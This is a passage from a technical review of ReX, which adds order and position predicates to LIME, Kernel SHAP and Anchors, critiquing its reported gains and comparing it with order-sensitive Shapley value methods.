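Keeping the samples close to the original, as LIME tries to do, can also remove most of the evidence about order. C-LIME alters at most three units at a time in most of its experiments. In the sentence about lectures, five words separate "never" from "fails", so deleting three of them still leaves two in between. Swapping "attends" and "fails" puts "never" directly before "fails", but only 2 of the 55 possible swaps in the full sentence do this. With this limit, few samples would show the effect Liu and Zhang report. LIME's distance weighting also needs care, because if the distance depends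 only on which words are present, $ba$ is at distance zero from $ab$ and gets as much weight as the original.

### Are Kernel SHAP's weights still Shapley values?

Lundberg and Lee proved that Kernel SHAP returns Shapley values if every combination of ones and zeros occurs, the samples have the right weights, and there is no penalty on large coefficients.

The sample weights affect the attributions even for ordinary features. According to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), Hammer and Holzman proved that an unconstrained fit with equal weights gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the others. If a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

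Temporal predicates violate the condition that every combination occurs. The three features in the worked example have eight combinations of ones and zeros, but only five can come from a sequence. The missing combinations did no harm in that example because the fit had no error, and such a fit is the best one whatever the sample weights.

If the model instead outputs 1 for both $ab$ and $ba$, the order of the elements no longer matters, so "a before b" should get zero. This follows from the null-player rule, one of the conditions that define the Shapley value, under which a player in a game who never adds anything to a group receives nothing (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017, *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*).

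Kernel SHAP has to match the model exactly on the empty and the original sequence, which requires an intercept of 0 and weights that add up to 1. The three remaining sequences, $a$, $b$ and $ba$, have equal sample weights, so the regression minimizes

$$\phi_a^2+\phi_b^2+(\phi_a+\phi_b-1)^2,\qquad \phi_{a<b}=1-\phi_a-\phi_b.$$

The minimum is at $\phi_a=\phi_b=1/3$, which leaves $\phi_{a<b}=1/3$. The order predicate gets a third of the credit even though the model ignores order. The predicate is true only for the original sequence, so its coefficient accounts for whatever the other two features don't explain there.

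ReX also has predicates that are true whenever both elements are present, in either order. Adding one makes the fit exact, with a weight of 1 for the pair and 0 for everything else. These weights describe the model correctly, but they still differ from the Shapley values of "a" and "b", which are 1/2 each if the program can only keep or delete them.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, show how to convert such results. They add columns for sets of features to Kernel SHAP's regression, each equal to 1 when the whole set is present, and prove that

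$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}=\phi_i+\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\phi_S}{|S|}.$$

Each set's weight must be divided equally among its members, so "a" gets $0+1/2$. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that if the user only wants Shapley values and every sampled subset comes with its complement, the extra columns for pairs are unnecessary because ordinary Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates. Neither result covers "a before b", because $ab$ and $ba$ contain the same elements and no set of presence features can distinguish them.

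*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes Faigle and Kern's version of the Shapley value, in which some players can join only after others. If "a before b" can join only after "a" and "b", there are two possible orders of joining. For the model that ignores order, averaging over them gives the correct values of 1/2 for "a", 1/2 for "b" and 0 for "a before b".

This approach works less well for a realistic set of predicates. With three elements and no repeats, "a before b" and "b before c" together imply "a before c", and a rule about who must join first can't express that. There is also no agreed extension of the Shapley value. Stern and Tettenhorst compare theirs with Faigle and Kern's in a game where one player has a left glove, two each have a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. If one right-glove player refuses to join first, Stern and Tettenhorst's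 method gives that player 3/10 and the other right-glove player 1/5, while Faigle and Kern's gives both 1/4.

Two other properties of Kernel SHAP fail as well:

- **Absent features no longer score zero.** Lundberg and Lee require this of any feature missing from the original. But 672 of the 1,161 predicates for a six-word sentence are false of the original, and the regression can give them weights. If a model outputs 1 only for $ba$, a surrogate for $ab$ can give "b before a" a weight of 1. This is useful for predicting the effect of a swap, but it isn't part of a Shapley explanation of $ab$.
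- **The sample weights lose their meaning.** The formula uses the number of true features, and the original normally gets infinite weight because all its features are true. With the full vocabulary for $(a,b)$, the original makes only 23 of 47 predicates true. The single element "a" makes six true and would get over three million times as much weight. An implementation has to count something else, such as how many original elements remain.

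The weights in ReX's version of Kernel SHAP are therefore regression coefficients rather than Shapley values. The regression can still predict the model's outputs well, and users should judge the weights by how accurately it does so. OrdShap, which was designed to score position, instead defines its scores first and derives a regression from the definition.

### Anchors can find shorter rules

Anchors doesn't need to divide credit among predicates, so overlap causes it less trouble. If two predicates cover the same samples, either makes an equally good rule. In the original worked example, where the model outputs 1 only for $ab$, the search would compare candidates like these:

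| Rule | Sequences it covers | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" present | a, ab, ba | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| "a" and "b" both present | ab, ba | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| "a" before "b" | ab | 1/5 | 1 |

No rule made from presence features reaches the usual precision target of 0.95, so a search limited to them would fail after trying every combination. With the order predicate, the search can stop after adding one condition.

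Liu and Zhang's heart trace shows the same effect on real data. Their plain anchor for an alarm at reading 428 fixes the values of the eight readings from 412 to 419. The search adds one condition per round, so it needs at least eight rounds. The anchor with temporal information needs only one 2-D predicate, for readings 413 and 425.

However, each round has more candidates. For a six-word sentence without repeats, 489 predicates are true of the original and could start a rule, compared with six positional ones. If the search keeps the ten best rules, the next round could involve comparing nearly 5,000 pairs, rather than at most 15 with positional predicates. ReX saves time only if good short rules end the search early enough to make up for the extra comparisons.

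### Turning generated text into a number

LIME and Kernel SHAP need a number as the model's output, but a language model that answers questions returns text. Liu and Zhang convert the text to a number with a scalarizer, a function from MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' framework for explaining generated text. The scalarizer uses the original answer as a fixed reference and measures how much each altered input changes the output relative to it.

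If the program can see the model's probabilities, it can score the original answer directly, much as ContextCite does. It computes the average log probability of that answer's tokens, given the altered input $z$:

$$S(z)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},z\bigr).$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower simply because they have more tokens. Classification is the special case with one token, the predicted class.

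A model answers "Who taught Plato?" with "Socrates". Swapping the first and last words gives "Plato taught who?", and the right answer becomes Aristotle. Suppose the swap lowers the probability of "Socrates" from 0.9 to 0.05 (these numbers are invented). If the name is one token, $S$ falls from −0.11 to −3.00, and the regression can attribute the drop to the order of "who" and "Plato". A presence feature can't explain the drop because both questions contain the same words.

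Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this scalarizer needs probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary. Some web interfaces provide only a few of the most probable tokens, and an altered input can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens aren't among them. Heavy deletion and swapping make this more likely.

If only text is available, the program generates a new answer with the model and compares it with the original. It can measure the similarity of the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) or use BERTScore, which matches the answers token by token. The choice affects the explanation. For example, an embedding model might rate "Socrates" and "Aristotle" as similar because both are Greek philosophers, and the surrogate would then understate the effect of the swap.

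In tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations based on log probability did well under three measures of change, so they recommend using log probability where possible. Among the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to it. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful, but the survey measured how convincing the explanations looked.

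Liu and Zhang applied LIME and Kernel SHAP in this way to Llama 2 on 100 sentences from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They didn't adapt Anchors, which depends on whether an output is the same as the original. For generated text, that would require a cutoff for how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

### Cost and run times

For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the total time is the time to run the target model on the samples plus the time to fit the regression. Liu and Zhang use the same number of model calls with and without ReX, so only the regression gets slower. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of samples, $|X_s|$, and the square of the number of columns. With one column per word, it is $O(n^2|X_s|)$. With a window of $w$, each word has on the order of $w$ partners and $w$ distances for each partner, or about $nw^2$ columns in total.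 Squaring this gives

$$O(n^2|X_s|)\;\longrightarrow\;O(n^2w^4|X_s|).$$

For heart traces, Liu and Zhang used the last 20 readings before the alarm, without a narrower window. The number of columns grows with the cube of the number of readings, so the computation rises from $O(20^2|X_s|)$ to $O(20^6|X_s|)$.

These formulas leave out constant factors, such as the five operators. For a window of 5, the factor $w^4$ is 625, but a 20-word sentence goes from 20 columns to 5,645, and the square of that ratio is about 80,000. The regression is still quick compared with running a large model. The table gives the average seconds per explanation without and with ReX.

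| Target model | Anchors | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sentiment | 0.43 → 0.76 | 0.15 → 3.98 | 0.13 → 3.97 |
| BERT, sentiment | 1.87 → 1.92 | 1.23 → 5.04 | 1.23 → 5.45 |
| T5, sentiment | 11.06 → 10.03 | 2.82 → 7.41 | 3.50 → 7.93 |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 14.05 → 8.72 | 4.12 → 8.27 | 4.02 → 8.08 |
| Llama 2, sentiment | 612.78 → 276.54 | 239.55 → 241.76 | 289.38 → 297.90 |
| Recurrent network, heart traces | 460.30 → 371.40 | 245.20 → 263.30 | 267.40 → 291.40 |
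| Llama 2, text generation | – | 398.77 → 404.08 | 424.55 → 429.61 |

ReX adds about four seconds to LIME's running time for each of the four smaller sentiment models. This makes explaining the LSTM about 27 times slower, though it still takes only four seconds. For Llama 2, the increase is about 1%.

ReX makes Anchors faster on the larger models, most of all on Llama 2, where the average time falls by 55%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the KL-LUCB search, which often finishes sooner with temporal predicates. When each model call is slow, avoiding calls saves more time than the additional predicates add. Calls to the LSTM and BERT are fast, and ReX makes Anchors slightly slower on them.

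The speedup is less consistent in the preprint, where ReX reduced Anchors' average time on heart traces from 665.3 to 476.4 seconds but increased it from 48.3 to 77.2 seconds for a sentiment LSTM and from 63.1 to 86.0 seconds for a small transformer. Plain Anchors also took about a hundred times as long on the LSTM as in the later paper. A likely reason is that the preprint's sampler runs BERT on every altered sentence. This makes sampling slow even when the target model is fast, so a search with more candidates can take longer.

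## How much the explanations improve, and how that was measured

ReX adds thousands of predicates and usually some running time, so its explanations should predict the target model better than those made without ReX. Liu and Zhang tested this on three tasks. The main one was sentiment analysis, where they explained the predictions of an LSTM and four transformers (BERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2) on 1,821 test sentences from film reviews. For anomaly detection, they explained a recurrent network's alarms on the nine anomalous heart traces in its test set. For text generation, they explained Llama 2's answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions.

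### Scores with and without ReX

An anchor's scores are its coverage and precision on altered inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP produce a weighted sum $g$, so Liu and Zhang used it to predict the target model's output on each altered input and averaged a performance measure $L$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(x)}\bigl[L(f(z),g(z))\bigr].$$

The metrics for the classifiers were accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of altered inputs on which the surrogate and the target model agree. AUROC is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random input that the target model labels positive than to a random one it labels negative, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For generated text, the metric was mean squared error, so lower is better.

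These are the results for Anchors, without and with ReX:

| Target model | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.87 → 10.77 | 84.74 → 86.48 |
| BERT | 2.46 → 12.07 | 82.64 → 84.04 |
| T5 | 1.29 → 11.78 | 81.74 → 84.04 |
| GPT-2 | 8.08 → 10.26 | 82.03 → 82.54 |
| Llama 2 | 1.75 → 10.35 | 79.15 → 80.20 |
| Recurrent network, heart traces | 4.60 → 8.70 | 90.40 → 89.10 |

Average coverage rises from 3.3% to 10.7%, which Liu and Zhang report as a 218.7% improvement. The gain is over 800% for T5 but only 27% for GPT-2, whose plain anchors already covered 8.08%. Even with ReX, the average anchor applies to only about one in ten altered inputs.

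Precision barely changes, and it falls slightly on the heart traces. This is expected, because Anchors doesn't optimize precision beyond a set threshold, so better predicates mainly increase coverage. Precision is also only 79% to 90%, which is more surprising because Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for at least 95%. Perhaps these experiments used a lower threshold, or the search often ended without reaching it.

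LIME and Kernel SHAP improve on every classifier:

| Target model | LIME accuracy (%) | LIME AUROC | Kernel SHAP accuracy (%) | Kernel SHAP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.47 → 75.09 | 0.604 → 0.887 | 63.64 → 86.10 | 0.613 → 0.879 |
| BERT | 55.78 → 68.20 | 0.584 → 0.927 | 58.02 → 83.75 | 0.593 → 0.890 |
| T5 | 66.66 → 86.99 | 0.603 → 0.924 | 66.24 → 73.62 | 0.590 → 0.909 |
| GPT-2 | 51.46 → 69.03 | 0.533 → 0.759 | 56.06 → 69.34 | 0.578 → 0.711 |
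| Llama 2 | 54.35 → 62.68 | 0.521 → 0.728 | 51.06 → 61.81 | 0.536 → 0.680 |
| Recurrent network, heart traces | 62.30 → 80.10 | 0.575 → 0.763 | 62.90 → 77.40 | 0.557 → 0.716 |

Accuracy and AUROC can rank methods differently. On BERT, ReX's version of LIME has an accuracy of 68.20% but an AUROC of 0.927, the highest in the table. It ranks the altered sentences well from most negative to most positive, but puts the boundary between the labels in the wrong place. Kernel SHAP ranks the sentences slightly less well but labels 83.75% of them correctly. AUROC is therefore the better guide to what a surrogate has learned about the words.

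The accuracy figures also lack a simple baseline that always predicts the label the target model gave the original input. If BERT gives more than 68.20% of the altered sentences the same label as the original, this baseline would beat ReX's LIME on accuracy, though its AUROC would be 0.5.

On generated text, ReX lowers LIME's error from 0.187 to 0.054 and Kernel SHAP's from 0.069 to 0.028. With ReX, both have lower errors than C-LIME (0.137) and L-SHAP (0.065), two variants made for language models. Changing only the fitting method, from LIME to Kernel SHAP, lowers the error by 0.118, almost as much as adding ReX to LIME does (0.133).

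Liu and Zhang ran paired t-tests on the 20 comparisons between a method and its ReX version, and found the improvement significant with over 99% confidence. It is harder to tell which part of ReX produces the improvement, and the answer depends on the inputs used in the test.

### Which altered inputs the test used

A plain explanation, as Liu and Zhang define it, describes inputs of one fixed length, so it is at a disadvantage when the test inputs vary in length.

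In a revised version of the preprint, Liu and Zhang say they used the perturbation models that vary length to generate 10,000 altered inputs for each original, then scored Anchors and LIME on these inputs both with and without ReX. The published paper is less clear about which inputs they used. They compute the scores over "the distribution D from the perturbation model", but they have described two perturbation models by then, and $D$ is their symbol for the samples that keep the original length.

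The results suggest that they used ReX's samples for every method again. If all the test sentences had kept their length and order, each original word would be either in its place or replaced, and positional predicates could record that. Temporal predicates could then add little except joint effects between words, which seem unlikely to explain the rise in LIME's AUROC on BERT from 0.584 to 0.927.

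Positional predicates do badly on ReX's samples because, as deleting the first word showed, a deletion shifts every later word. Ignoring swaps, replacements and repeated words, if a program deletes each word with probability $q$, the word at position $i$ still matches only if the program keeps it and every word before it, which happens with probability $(1-q)^i$. When $q = 0.5$, half of the samples have no true positional predicates, and the average number is below one however long the sentence is. A lower deletion rate helps, but not enough. At a rate of 0.1, a 20-word sentence keeps 18 words on average, but fewer than eight of them stay in their original positions.

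Some researchers test rules on data that no explanation method has altered. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) defines a rule's coverage as the share of real test series that satisfy it, and its confidence as the share of those series to which the classifier gives the expected label. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) separately reports coverage on the original data set and on 100 artificial inputs, because a real data set may contain too few suitable inputs. This shortage would be a serious problem for sentences, since very few film reviews contain both "never" and "fails". It would be worse for ReX's heart-trace rules, which match only the exact recorded values. Altered inputs are probably unavoidable here, so the baselines need to handle them.

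### An improvement without any effect of order

A model that ignores word order can produce the same pattern of results. For example, a hypothetical model might label a text positive exactly when it contains the word "good". If the original text is "The film was good", deleting words in every possible way gives 16 texts, eight of which contain "good".

Plain LIME, fitted to altered sentences of four words, would learn that "good" at place four makes the text positive. Among the 16 texts, "good" is at place four only in the original. A surrogate that tests for "good" anywhere gets every text right:

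| Explanation uses | Surrogate's accuracy | Surrogate's AUROC | Anchor's coverage | Anchor's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" at place four | 56% | 0.56 | 6% | 100% |
| "good" anywhere | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |

The positional surrogate is right about the original and the eight texts without "good", or nine out of 16. These scores are close to plain LIME's 55.78% and 0.584 on BERT only by coincidence. But the table also has the other features of Liu and Zhang's results, without any contribution from order: coverage rises several times over, precision stays level, and the surrogate's AUROC goes from near chance to high.

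ReX's vocabulary contains many tests for whether a word appears anywhere in the input, such as "first place or later", and these could account for much of the reported improvement. The LIME package uses such tests by default, so many people who run LIME on text already use a setup closer to the second row of the table than to Liu and Zhang's plain baseline.

The first version of the preprint supports this reading. Liu and Zhang simulated a user who follows a LIME explanation, and recorded how often the explanation gave a usable prediction and how often that prediction was right. (In the revised version, a sentiment prediction counted as usable if the weighted sum was above 0.1 or below −0.1.) On sentences, ReX raised the share of usable predictions from 10.6% to 36.5%, while the share of those that were right went from 74.8% to 74.7%. On heart traces, the usable share rose from 8.1% to 31.1%,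 and the share of those that were right rose from 87.7% to 88.4%. ReX extended LIME to many more inputs without making its predictions more reliable. That is still an improvement, since the additional inputs may have been harder, but it is also what one would expect from presence features.

Pham and colleagues' shuffling experiment supports this, because most of the film reviews that were labelled correctly kept their labels when their words were fully shuffled. For models like these, word order probably explains a small part of the improvement and the presence of particular words explains most of it, although Liu and Zhang's experiments can't establish the proportions.

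### What the ablation leaves open

In an ablation, Liu and Zhang ran LIME on the sentiment models with the full ReX vocabulary, with the 1-D predicates removed, and with the 2-D predicates removed, to see how much each kind contributed. Each kind alone improved on plain LIME, and using both improved on it more.

Both the 1-D and 2-D predicates include tests that ignore order. Without the 2-D predicates, LIME can still use 1-D predicates to test whether a word is present. Without the 1-D predicates, it can still use a 2-D predicate with a very low threshold, such as $j-i\ge -5$, which is true of nearly every sample that contains both words. Each reduced version can therefore avoid relying on fixed positions without learning anything about order.

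The improvement from adding 2-D predicates to 1-D ones is more informative. The 1-D predicates already cover single words, so the additional improvement should come mostly from pairs. But the ablation doesn't show whether a pair matters because of its order, as with "never" directly before "fails", or just because both words are present.

A comparison that did would fit every surrogate to the same samples, with deletions and swaps, and score them all on a fresh set of the same kind. The vocabularies would grow step by step:

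| Vocabulary | What a better score than the previous row would show |
|---|---|
| None: always repeat the original label | – |
| Each word at its original place | Words in place help predict the output |
| Each word anywhere | Fixed positions were holding the surrogate back |
| The same, plus pairs of words in any order | Words have joint effects |
| The same, plus place, order and distance | Position or order matters |

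Order may affect only a few samples, so its effect on an average could be small. A more sensitive test would use pairs of samples that contain the same words in different orders and receive different labels from the target model. A surrogate that only considers which words are present must predict the same label for both samples, so it gets one of them right and scores 50%. If a surrogate with order features scored 80% on such pairs, the 30-point difference would come entirely from position and order.

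### The heart-trace example

The same doubt applies to one of Liu and Zhang's main illustrations, the alarm on a heart trace. The plain anchor fixes eight readings, while the ReX anchor needs only readings 413 and 425, with at least three others between them. Liu and Zhang say the ReX explanation is more faithful and gives users more meaningful information.

It is certainly shorter. It also seems to reveal something about timing, which would be valuable because the interval between two events on a heart trace can matter medically. But the original has eleven readings in between, so deletion breaks the condition only if it removes at least nine of them. With a coin toss for each reading, the chance of this is

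$$\frac{\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}+\binom{11}{2}}{2^{11}}=\frac{67}{2048}\approx 3.3\%,$$

and at lower deletion rates it is smaller still. Ignoring swaps, more than 96% of the samples that keep both readings also satisfy the condition on their distance. A rule that required only the two values would cover almost the same samples.

So the network may respond to the interval, or the search may have picked one of many nearly equivalent conditions. One could test this by keeping both readings and varying the number of readings between them from zero to eleven. If the alarm stops when fewer than three remain, the condition describes the network's behavior, but if it continues, the search chose the distance arbitrarily.

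The averages for heart traces also come from only nine inputs, so a single trace can shift them considerably. In the revised preprint, Liu and Zhang report a 1,310.1% relative gain in an anchor's coverage on one input, while the average gain was 90.5%. Their chart of the individual gains omits the traces for which plain Anchors found no explanation.

### The comparison with DecompX

In their abstract, Liu and Zhang say that ReX lets model-agnostic methods outperform "a state-of-the-art model-specific technique on its target model". That technique, DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023), uses BERT's internal calculations to assign each token a share of the output. On BERT, it has an accuracy of 60.80% and an AUROC of 0.601, which is a little better than LIME and Kernel SHAP alone but much worse than either with ReX.

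DecompX's scores describe how each token in a sentence contributed to one output. The method wasn't built for this test and has no formula for predicting the output on a different sentence. To make such predictions, one has to add up the scores of the tokens that remain in the altered sentence, which requires deciding when a token counts as remaining. If a token must be at its original position, DecompX has the same handicap as plain LIME. Its AUROC is very close to those of plain LIME (0.584) and plain Kernel SHAP (0.593), which fits this explanation.

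A deletion test, which hides the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes, would suit DecompX better. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses two such measures and cites the DecompX paper as a source. One, called AOPC, is the average fall in the probability of the original label as the test hides a growing percentage of the most important features. The other is the share of these altered inputs that keep their label. The ReX experiments use neither measure. The published comparison shows that ReX's surrogates are better at predicting BERT's labels for altered sentences, but it doesn't show that they are better at identifying the words behind a given label.

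### The student study

Liu and Zhang also tested whether people can use the explanations. They recruited 19 computer science undergraduates who had studied machine learning but had never used explanation methods. In each of five tests, the students saw a sentence, the sentiment LSTM's label for it, a plain anchor and a ReX anchor. They then predicted the LSTM's labels for ten new sentences, answering "positive", "negative" or "I don't know".

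Coverage here is the share of answers other than "I don't know", and precision is the share of those that matched the LSTM. The table gives the results for plain anchors and ReX anchors:

| Test | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 → 61.9 | 70.6 → 81.2 |
| 2 | 44.0 → 69.5 | 47.4 → 99.4 |
| 3 | 37.0 → 80.5 | 18.1 → 73.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 → 71.5 | 47.4 → 84.1 |
| 5 | 43.5 → 60.5 | 57.8 → 97.7 |
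| Average | 43.9 → 68.8 | 48.3 → 87.3 |

This is a large difference, and it was measured in the students' own predictions rather than in a score computed by a program. However, students using the plain anchors did worse on average than a coin toss. In the third test, only 18.1% of their predictions were right, so the plain anchor must have repeatedly led them to the wrong label.

In the revised preprint, Liu and Zhang attribute this to students ignoring a limit of plain anchors, which strictly apply only to sentences of the original length. Students often used the anchor when they should have answered "I don't know", which happened in 24.8% of all answers. If that is a share of the answers given with plain anchors, more than half of the students' actual predictions (24.8 out of 43.9) were mistakes of this kind. Such mistakes were rare with ReX anchors.

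This finding is the best argument for Liu and Zhang's choice of test inputs. People apply explanations to sentences of other lengths, and a reader told that "never" and "fails" make a sentence positive will not check the sentence's length before using the rule. An explanation that is correct only for seven-word sentences will mislead such readers, so testing on other lengths matters in practice.

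But the finding also depends heavily on how the anchors are presented. In Liu and Zhang's examples, a plain anchor appears as a set of words, such as {never, fails}, with no mention of places or length. Most people would take this to mean that the two words can be anywhere, but the program had checked a rule in which each word stays at its original place. An anchor built from presence features would match the students' reading, and its precision would be measured on sentences of many lengths. The study doesn't include such an anchor, so it can't show how much of the students' improvement came from information about order.

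The user study also lacks a group without explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues included in their study of Anchors. Without one, the results don't show whether ReX anchors helped the students or plain anchors confused them. The new sentences also came from ReX's own perturbation model. Students working with real reviews might see fewer sentences in which a deletion or swap makes the plain anchor predict the model's output incorrectly.

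### Earlier figures and later work

The preprint's scores differ a lot from the published ones. In the first version, anchors for the sentiment LSTM covered 5.0% of altered inputs at 99.0% precision without ReX, and 21.3% at 97.1% precision with it. The published coverage figures are about half of those or less, and the precision figures are more than ten points lower.

Several changes could account for this. Coverage and precision both depend on the sampler, and Liu and Zhang replaced one that swapped only neighbouring words with one that can swap any two. They also used 1,821 test sentences instead of 2,210, probably because the two-label version of the data set leaves out neutral sentences. For LIME, they replaced coverage and precision with accuracy and AUROC, so the published scores count every altered input, including those for which the surrogate does not clearly favour either label.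 Comparing raw scores across versions is of little use, but ReX increased the coverage of anchors in every version.

The student results, in contrast, are the same in the revised preprint and the published paper. The students therefore probably saw anchors from the earlier system, which had a smaller vocabulary and milder swaps.

No independent group appears to have replicated the ReX experiments. The clearest later use is by Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory. They keep the shared workflow of predicates, samples and fitting, but their predicates test for concepts, such as a topic in a review, instead of words. A language model rewrites the text to add or remove a concept. They don't use temporal predicates.

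They also compare their concept-based explanations with plain ones on inputs altered the way the plain methods alter them, "for a fair comparison". Anchors still improved under this stricter condition, with coverage for BERT on film reviews rising from 3.9% to 24.5%. Low coverage for plain anchors therefore does not by itself show that a test was unfair.

A similar test could be run on ReX, using samples with swaps but no deletions. Replacing words wouldn't be enough because it never changes their order. With swaps alone, every sentence would keep its length and each swap would affect only two positional predicates. The test would then fairly measure how well plain LIME predicts without information about where the words moved.

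## Shapley values that score position

ReX describes position and order with thousands of extra yes-or-no features, and its version of Kernel SHAP no longer returns Shapley values. The main alternative extends the Shapley value so that each element gets one score for being in the input and another for its place. This method needs no list of predicates and keeps most of the original guarantees. However, an element's score can't show which other element it depends on.

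### Averaging ordinary scores by position

The simplest method leaves the Shapley value unchanged. In *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, Dickinson and Meyer (2022) explain LSTMs that predict properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They run Kernel SHAP on every peptide in a test set and average the scores for each amino acid at each position, which gives a grid of 20 amino acids by ten positions. For a model that predicts binding to an immune protein of the rhesus macaque, the grid showed a strong preference for serine, threonine or proline at the second position. Earlier laboratory experiments had found a similar pattern, with serine or threonine at the second position and proline at the third.

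PoSHAP compares different peptides that have the same amino acid in different places. It never moves an amino acid within a peptide, so it describes a model's average behavior and not its response to one input. It also needs a fixed number of positions, so Dickinson and Meyer, whose peptides have eight to ten amino acids, pad the shorter ones to ten with an "END" token.

An average by position can also reflect how the training data was assembled. *Optimizing genomic language models for promoter prediction* computes such averages for models that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. When the negative training examples were shuffled promoters, importance peaked about 90 letters after the point where copying starts. The peak was absent when the negative examples were random fragments of other DNA.

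Language models also have general positional biases. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses gradients to measure how much each position matters when a model predicts the next word. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern in four transformers, with a correlation above 0.99. A high average score for the first position may therefore reflect only a general bias towards the beginning of the input. Testing whether a particular word's position matters in a particular sentence requires moving that word.

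### A game with twice as many players

*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) treats a sequence of $n$ elements as a game with $2n$ players. Each element supplies two players, an occurrence feature for being in the input and an order feature for being in its original position. Each player's score is its ordinary Shapley value in this game.

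The six words in "He never fails in any exam" each have an occurrence feature and an order feature, which makes 12 players and 4,096 subsets. To compute the output for one subset, the program replaces each element with a mask token or a random word if its occurrence feature is missing, so the sequence always has $n$ elements. It also moves the elements whose order features are missing, and averages the model's output over the resulting sequences.

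Lu and Datta define two ways to move them. Under the absolute-position intervention, elements with order features stay exactly where they are, and the program shuffles the others among the remaining places. Under the relative-order intervention, elements with order features keep their distances from one another but can slide along the sequence as a group, and the others fill the gaps in random order. For the sequence $(a,b,c,d)$ with the order features of $a$ and $b$ present, the possible sequences are:

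| Intervention | Possible sequences | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | abcd, abdc | "a" is first and "b" is second |
| Relative order | abcd, abdc, cabd, dabc, cdab, dcab | "a" is directly before "b" |

The two interventions roughly match ReX's two kinds of temporal predicate, since one fixes the positions of elements and the other fixes the distances between them. They give the same result when the first and last elements both have their order features, because the group then cannot shift.

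### How the credit is divided

The two-element model from before outputs 1 if $a$ comes before $b$ and 0 otherwise. In this example, a masked element counts as neither $a$ nor $b$. With both elements present but no order features, the program shuffles them, and the average output is 1/2. Under the absolute intervention, adding either order feature raises the average to 1, because fixing one element's position also fixes the other's. Under the relative intervention, adding one order feature has no effect, because a single element can still move to any position. The average reaches 1 only when both order features are present.

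| Model outputs 1 when | Intervention | Occurrence score of each element | Order score of each element |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" comes before "b" | Absolute | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| "a" comes before "b" | Relative | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Both are present, in either order | Either | 1/2 | 0 |

The four scores always add up to the model's output of 1. In the last row, the order scores are zero, as they should be for a model that ignores order. ReX's version of Kernel SHAP gave "a before b" a third of the credit in the same situation. Lu and Datta avoid this error because any combination of their players describes a set of real sequences, which isn't true of temporal predicates.

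In the first two rows, the order features get only 1/12 or 1/4 of the total credit, even though this model's output depends entirely on order once both elements are present. Their share is small because a random shuffle leaves $a$ before $b$ half the time, and because order can't matter until both elements are present. A small order score is therefore weak evidence that order has little effect on a model's output.

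### Early results on language models

Lu and Datta first tested their scores on models whose correct explanations they knew. They trained LSTMs and small transformers on sequences of eight symbols in three separate tasks, which were to detect a duplicate at the start, in neighbouring places, or anywhere. A sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 is positive in all three. Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three models, with equal credit for the first two symbols. The new method also correctly gave those symbols order scores in the first two tasks and none in the third.

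The choice of intervention also mattered. Relative order scores spread evenly over all eight symbols for the model that detects a duplicate pair at the start, because moving any symbol tends to push the pair away from the start. The scores concentrated on the pair for the model that detects neighbouring duplicates.

On the LSTMs, the correlation with the known answer was 0.97 for absolute scores, 0.90 for relative scores and 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values. Ordinary Shapley values have no order scores, so Lu and Datta set those scores to zero. Even perfect occurrence scores would then average only about 0.77 over the three tasks. On occurrence alone, all three methods reached 0.99. Gradient-based methods are a more useful comparison because they can produce order scores for transformers by treating position as a separate input. Their correlations were between 0.05 and 0.40.

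The next experiment used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models rely on shared words. "The doctors visited the lawyers" doesn't imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but a BERT model trained on ordinary inference data usually predicts that it does. Lu and Datta compared this model with two others that researchers had trained to resist the mistake. One was trained on extra examples with inverted sentences, and the other was trained further on examples that a bag-of-words model can't learn. The table gives the total scores on pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A positive score pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

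| BERT model | Occurrence total | Order total | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy when both sentences are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Extra inverted sentences | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Extra training on hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

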